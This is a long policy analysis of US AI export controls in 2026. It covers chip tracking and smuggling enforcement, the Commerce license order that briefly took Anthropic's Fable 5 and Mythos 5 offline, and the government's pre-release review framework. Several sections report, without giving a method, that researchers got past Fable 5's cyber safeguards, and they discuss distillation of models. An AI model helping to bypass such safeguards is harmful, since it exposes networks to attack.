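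As Rehman quotes it, the requirement applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data center would apparently be exempt unless it changed hands. Commerce would need another way to check the many thousands of chips already sold abroad.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Rehman expected the final text in December.

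Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025, David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a company blog post that building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. Foreign customers might also choose another supplier if they thought Washington could spy on their chips or turn them off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

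The objection about kill switches is weak against this bill, because a chip can prove its location without letting anyone disable it. Any added software can have flaws, though, and a flaw in every Nvidia chip would be valuable to attackers. The committee's text permits an audit at the data center instead, which would avoid that risk.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures, although they never put this in writing. His account makes the industry's doubts about feasibility look weaker, but Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. In December 2025, the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. But the tool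 is voluntary and meant for honest customers, so it doesn't have to withstand an owner who is trying to evade tracking, and it does not show that tracking would stop smugglers.

Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, Sputnik reported. They acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill, but their argument is plausible because BIS might approve more sales to a country like Malaysia if it could confirm where the chips were.

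Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. This requirement could make a smuggled chip useless, rather than only reveal that it was missing. It would also be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia warned about.

### Enforcement by Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a suspect in Singapore on their own authority. They need the local government to do it, or at least to let them visit. That government will normally act only if someone has broken its own laws.

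Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors have instead charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers. The offense carries up to 20 years in prison, so it can be a strong substitute, but it does not apply if the supplier knows where the servers are really going, because the supplier has not been deceived. Such a sale may violate US law without being fraud in Singapore.

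Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses including this kind of fraud. It charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The new charges concern purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server had eight chips, the total would be 7,336, far more than in the Florida indictment.

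The United States and Singapore have sometimes shared information poorly, as in the Megaspeed case. The United States opened its investigation in 2024 and Singapore opened its own in February 2025, but Singapore says it learned of US interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June 2025 inspection. It then asked for US help in getting information from Supermicro, a US server maker that Singapore says was cooperating only to a limited extent. Singapore says it raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but has received little help.

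This account comes only from Singapore, and US investigators may have had good reasons to protect their own case. But it complicates BIS's decision in November 2026 to require licenses for Singapore because of the risk of diversion. Without records held in the United States, Singapore could not easily prove that servers had been diverted.

The day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed that Singapore was still investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

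Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin. A smuggler who sends H100s from Johor to China without a permit breaks Malaysian law as well as American law, and Malaysian customs officers can act without a US request.

Authorities still have to find smuggled shipments. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's affiliate there, imports its own servers and chips for use in rented data centers, and that officials have visited those sites as part of routine monitoring (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry denied ever clearing either company. In November 2026, it was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported any of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). If the routine visits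 had included a full check of serial numbers against import records, the ministry should already have known how many chips, if any, were missing.

Taiwan matters because companies there make most of Nvidia's chips and assemble many of the servers. It has its own export control list, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply. But a permit requirement for named companies does little to stop a shipment to an unknown front company in Thailand. In the Houston case, the alleged smugglers gave Taiwan as a false destination, and checking such a claim requires Taiwanese delivery and customs records.

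## The June 2026 license requirement for two Anthropic models

Someone who only wants to use an AI model doesn't need to buy, rent or smuggle chips, because the developer runs the model in a data center and sends back the answers. Before June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to restrict this kind of access. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

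The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. A customer that had sued over it then dropped the case, so it is still unclear whether the government had the power to impose the requirement.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

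That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns about the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, the White House gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to take the model down, Quartz reports.

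Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. the same day and shut off both models within hours. Lutnick required a license for sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

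Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed them in an annex, which he could change at any time. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a license for Mythos 5. The license requirement for Fable 5 did not change.

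Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Some accounts, including *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), date the return of access to June 30.

| User and model | After June 12 | After June 26 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio, Fable 5 | No license, but no access | No license, but no access | No license |
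| Canadian citizen in Toronto, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |
| Canadian employee of a listed US company, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| British company not on the list, Mythos 5 | License | License | No license |

Officials thus cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. This makes sense because they could decide who used it, while Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on its safeguards. Oddly, though, this meant a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for the better-protected Fable 5.

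The withdrawal depended on promises from Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited the company's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

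### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States, but it took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Under the order, a license could be required because of a user's location or nationality. An American on vacation in Rome needed one because of the destination, and a French student in Boston needed one because of citizenship. Anthropic could have blocked most users in Rome by refusing connections from outside the United States, but this would not have blocked the student in Boston, because an internet connection shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Business accounts were also a problem, since an American company's staff can include people of many nationalities.

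Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but BIS can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes. Suppose ten million people had declared that they were Americans and 1% of the declarations were false:

10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000 foreign users without a license

Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic had good reason not to take that chance.

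With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have kept the models running for large American customers that already check their employees' citizenship, as defense contractors do. Mythos 5 would have been the easier of the two to keep running because it had few users. But if the government believed the danger was immediate, it would not have wanted to wait. The shutdown was total partly because officials wanted to act fast.

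### The same requirement for allies and adversaries

The EAR normally treat people and companies differently depending on their country, for deemed exports as well as chip sales, but Lutnick's letter removed these differences. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) objected that a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin had lost access, as if they were as dangerous as users in China or Iran. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, now needed a license to use the model because it was a foreign organization.

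The license requirement affected Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers. Legion had built its product with Fable 5 and had developers in Canada. The AI Diffusion Rule had put Canada in its first tier, and Canadian companies can still buy the strongest AI chips without a license. But Legion's Canadian developers needed a license to use Fable 5. They would have needed one even in New York if they were still foreign persons under US law.

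Semafor reported that the government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, exempting every ally would have left this route to Mythos open. But the government could have named the company in its letter, or exempted allied governments and let their companies apply for licenses. The concern about one South Korean partner does little to explain why a lawyer's software developer in Canada needed a license.

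Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The shutdown in the United States supports this view, because a government trying to pressure Europe would hardly have chosen a measure that also cut off American companies. The order's failure to distinguish between countries looks more like haste. Whatever the motive, users in Berlin lost access to the model and could not know when they would get it back.

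### The government's account

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public explanation the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that the next move was Anthropic's.

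Other officials were harsher. One accused the company of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another told Axios that Anthropic had known its safeguards could fail and released the model anyway.

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each called for a different remedy. If the problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could fix it. But Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could do little except wait for that. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, which called for screening users. All of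 these concerns could have been real, but Anthropic could not tell from them what it had to do to get the order lifted.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, makes such assessments. The government has not published an evaluation. Officials had little time for a new one because the order came a day after Jassy's call, although they had tested Fable 5 before its release.

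### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models could do the same things without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

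The approval and the later order are consistent, because officials could have been satisfied on June 9 and changed their minds when Amazon brought them new evidence.

The two sides disagree more seriously about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic later tested other models, named them and reported that even much weaker ones could reproduce the results. This is more evidence than the government has offered, and outsiders can try to repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also took Anthropic's side in an open letter. But the company had a strong interest in calling the flaw minor, since it had confidentially filed to go public and investors had recently valued it at more than $900 billion.

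Anthropic fixed the flaw during the talks. It says a new safeguard blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The fix partly supports Sacks, because it shows that Anthropic could do what officials had asked, though hardly in 90 minutes. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had found inadequate in June. Strong safeguards can still be too weak for a dangerous model, but the department has not explained how strong they needed to be.

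Some people suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic, but that is a poor explanation for the whole episode. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, which made the denial less convincing. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's main investors, which had no obvious reason to hurt the company, and the administration lifted the order in less than three weeks. The earlier dispute may still have made officials less patient with Anthropic.

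### The legal powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler told the House that the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which can approve license applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal authorities. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.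 The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes an export control expert as saying the department had never used the second power before.

Each authority covers part of what Lutnick did. Section 744.22 provides for letters to individual companies, but it applies to a short list of countries that does not include Canada or Japan. Section 4817 covers technologies rather than particular countries, so it fits a worldwide requirement better. But lawmakers have pointed out that Congress requires a process under that section, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

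The government could defend the worldwide requirement by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto under a false name, which is a real risk with any online service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

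Both authorities also apply only to items or technology that the government can control. The EAR define *technology* as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name any items for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 provided such information. He also did not use entry 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

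### Whether a user's prompt "releases" the model

Even if the government can control the models, it also has to show that giving someone access to them is an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, explains this problem most clearly.

A deemed export requires a *release*, which means revealing technology or source code to the foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing.

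A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code. An engineer who explains in conversation how a chip works can release technology, but Fable 5's summary of a contract doesn't reveal how the model produces summaries. If using the model doesn't release technology to the user, the deemed export rule gave the government no power to stop the French student in Boston from using it.

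For users abroad, the government can also rely on the basic definition of an export, which is sending an item out of the country. But Anthropic sends a user in Toronto text, not the model itself. BIS took a similar view of other online services in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

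The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. This makes the government's position harder to defend. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. BIS's own rule on remote access to chips also counts against the government's position, because it requires licenses for the chips going into the data centers and does not declare the rental itself an export.

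The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the company's staff work directly with the weights, and letting a foreign researcher do so is probably a release. But the order also threatened to exclude some of the people who could repair the safeguards, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

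Another argument against the government's position relies on § 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published technology and software from the regulations. If answering prompts released Fable 5, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public on June 9, three days before the letter. The government could reply that this was not publication, because Anthropic's terms restrict what customers may do with the model. That reply would be fairly strong for Fable 5 and stronger for Mythos 5, which the public never had access to.

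### Object code and distillation

The government's best answer is probably *distillation*, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, although the developer never gets the weights. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China could copy Mythos this way. Anthropic itself had warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers were extracting abilities from its models, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that a model's answers reveal nothing of value about the model.

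The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a computer translates it into *object code*, which it can run but people can barely understand. A skilled engineer can reverse engineer object code into something like the source code, but § 734.13(a)(2) of the EAR still excludes object code from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that answering a question should likewise not count as a deemed export just because the answer could be used for distillation.

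The case against the government is in one way stronger than the comparison suggests, because a person who receives object code gets a complete working copy of the program, while a person using Fable 5 gets only the answers. But the exclusion applies only to foreign persons inside the United States. Emailing a controlled program to Toronto is still an export, even as object code. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for the student in Boston than for Legion's developers in Canada.

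The concern about distillation also applies only to some users. It applies to a laboratory that collects ten million answers to train a rival model, but not to a developer checking a few lines of code. It could justify limits on how many questions an account can ask, or checks on customers that send suspicious patterns of questions, but it is a much weaker reason to require a license for one question from one person.

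### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggested that the government could also defend its order by arguing that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, even if export law does not treat the use of a model as an export.

Suppose a user in Toronto asks a model for help with a program for breaking into computer networks. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks is subject to the EAR, and technology includes information necessary to develop or use such items. If the model's answer contained that information, sending the answer to Toronto could be an export. The release would not be in dispute, because the user could read the answer.

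The theory also fits the government's stated worry about what the models could produce. But it would cover only certain answers, since a translated birthday card, for example, is not controlled technology. To justify a license requirement for all access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards let through so many dangerous answers that only a complete ban could stop them. Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed on this question of fact.

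The theory is therefore more convincing for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5. It also doesn't fit the letter well. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick required a license for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or controlled items. The essay adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

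This argument for the order has the best basis in the existing rules. It could support a narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to block specific kinds of cyber assistance for users without a license, but it gives much weaker support to an order that applied to everything two general-purpose models could do.

### Other ways to restrict the models

The Treasury Department's sanctions are one alternative, and they already restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which reaches further than the EAR in some respects but does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on information technology covers foreign threats to American networks, but it is aimed mainly at imports and so is poorly suited to American models sold to foreigners.

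Mayer Brown proposes a more orderly method within the EAR, in which BIS could place models with certain technical characteristics in 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. Every developer could then see whether its model was covered, which would answer the complaint that the government had singled out Anthropic. But BIS would first have to decide which characteristics make a model dangerous, and a published control would not by itself settle whether giving users access to a model is an export.

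### Questions from Congress

On June 18, while both models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. The four, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, asked 12 questions and requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

They asked whether Commerce had followed the process attached to § 4817, and what evidence it had of a risk from military intelligence users. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether officials had tested them all against one standard. Other questions were about who could restore access, by what criteria and how soon. These questions were sensible, because a company needs to see a standard before it can comply with it.

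In his July testimony, Kessler answered only some of these questions. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, since the June executive order on AI set up only a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may therefore find it hard to treat the process as voluntary, even if it doubts the letter to Anthropic was lawful. Challenging such a letter in court could take months, and losing its best model for that long might harm the developer more than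 agreeing to the government's requests.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and got its models back without a court's help. Legion, the Anthropic customer with the Canadian developers, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the judge to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, that access to a model is not a "release", and that the protection for informational materials applied. The last argument was unlikely to succeed because that protection is part of the sanctions law, and Lutnick had relied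 on a different statute.

The government would have had a procedural advantage because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review. Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority was a way around this, since courts are generally more willing to hear claims that an agency lacked the power to act than claims that it used its power badly.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, titled *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The judge did not have to decide whether using a model is an export. If Lutnick reimposes the requirement, a customer that loses access will have to file a new case,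 and another order that lasts only 18 days could end before a court rules on it.

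## Early access to new models and the position of allied governments

Lutnick's letters restricted two models that Anthropic had already released. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 to involve the government earlier. The order invites developers to show officials their most capable models before release and to choose the first outside users with the government. The White House has kept the detailed rules secret, so most public information about them comes from unnamed officials and industry sources.

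### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is aimed at models that are good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result makes a model a *covered frontier model*. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, decides whether each model qualifies.

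Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer could check its own training records to see whether a model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but under the order it has to ask the government. Keeping the test secret is reasonable, since publishing it might show attackers which abilities worry US officials most, but it makes releases harder to plan.

Suppose a developer that takes part in the process finishes a covered model on September 1. Officials can examine the model for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it. From October 1, the developer can give it to trusted partners, and later to the public. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release, and it sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. An unsigned draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking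 the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The partner stage is supposed to let defenders find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have a model of similar ability. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that should get help, but doesn't mention allied governments or foreign companies.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause does not forbid such a requirement, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring the clause.

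### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first developer to hold back a model at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cited another unnamed source, who told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

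OpenAI confirmed the request when it released the preview the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The company said it had shared its partners' participation with the government. This may mean only that it sent officials a list of partners, whereas Axios' source said the government had approved them.

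OpenAI executives said in a briefing on the day of the preview that the agencies had not yet written the rules the order called for, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI was therefore following a process that existed only in outline, two weeks after Anthropic had lost both of its newest models.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview. Such a short delay probably did little commercial harm. But even David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, objected to the direction of policy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that the United States would deviate "at our peril" from Trump's earlier strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

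### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline was August 1. Two days later, an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The order classifies the test but not the framework. The official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

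On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* gives the most detailed account of its contents, also from unnamed sources:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two.
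- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several offices take part in the review.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.

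The exclusion of open models is hard to justify by risk alone. If an open and a closed model are equally good at breaking into networks, the open one is harder to control because its developer can't take back published weights. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion makes more sense as competition policy, since Chinese developers would not submit their open models to Washington, so a review would delay only American ones. Officials have given no public reason for the exclusion.

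Secrecy may also keep companies out of a program that depends on volunteers. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies outside the briefing might not opt in because they know too little about it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) says that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for publication, and argues that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

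### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic used to pick its own early users through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same through a similar program called Daybreak. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organizations got access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government must now approve both programs' partner lists.

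An unnamed White House official answered that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because under the order developers and the government select partners together. It remains unclear who decides when they disagree.

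The selection criteria are no clearer. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports confusion about how the administration chooses members and describes membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A place on the list also has commercial value, because a bank that gets a model two months before its competitors can repair its software first.

Reports on the framework through mid-October name no allied government or foreign company that the administration has accepted as a trusted partner. The more than 100 organizations that Lutnick cleared for Mythos 5 in June were American. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. The administration could have kept acceptances secret, as it has the framework, but allies have no published criteria to meet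 and no obvious place to apply.

Foreign organizations had early access when the companies chose to give it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on the same day that Trump signed the order, partly to make amends with European organizations. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to add international partners for the newer Mythos 5.1 "as quickly as possible", which suggests that it no longer expected to decide on access alone.

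### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the process is voluntary "in name only". It argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is certain that OpenAI took note of the controls before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6.

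The administration can cite the text of the order, which OpenAI would not have violated by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. A license requirement normally makes it illegal to act without a license. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden called the approach "comparatively light-touch" next to the European Union's binding rules. They saw no penalties for staying out, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

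A limited preview is also not proof of coercion, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 without any government asking it to. But Altman made clear that OpenAI had planned an open launch this time, and after Kessler's July remark about BIS's "tools", other developers had reason to be careful about refusing government requests. No leading developer appears to have publicly refused one.

For the few companies with the strongest closed models, the process therefore works much like a license requirement, and in some ways it is worse for them. BIS publishes its license requirements and review policies for chips, so an exporter can see which standard applies. A developer that agrees to a private request has no formal decision to challenge. The Center for American Progress also warns that officials could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democratic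 National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

The Center wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to stop a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That would answer the main complaint about the June letters and the complaint about the framework.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

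Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models before release since its creation in 2023, but it has no legal right to them and depends on developers' cooperation. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organizations around the start of September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, although OpenAI rated that model's cyber capabilities as "critical".

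On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first "because they're American companies," and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

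That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, or with its tests of Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. The US government may have examined those models first, in which case AISI only had to wait until afterward. Anthropic also had a special reason to be careful, because Lutnick could restore the license requirement if the company broke its June promises.

Delaying British testers is a doubtful way to secure American systems first, though the goal is reasonable. AISI looks for weaknesses in a model and its safeguards, and its findings can help American users too. The developer, US officials and AISI all missed the flaw that Amazon found in Fable 5, which is a reason to want more testers before release, as long as they can keep the model secure.

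The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House did not immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on October 12 that AISI would keep its access and said he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored access covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying.

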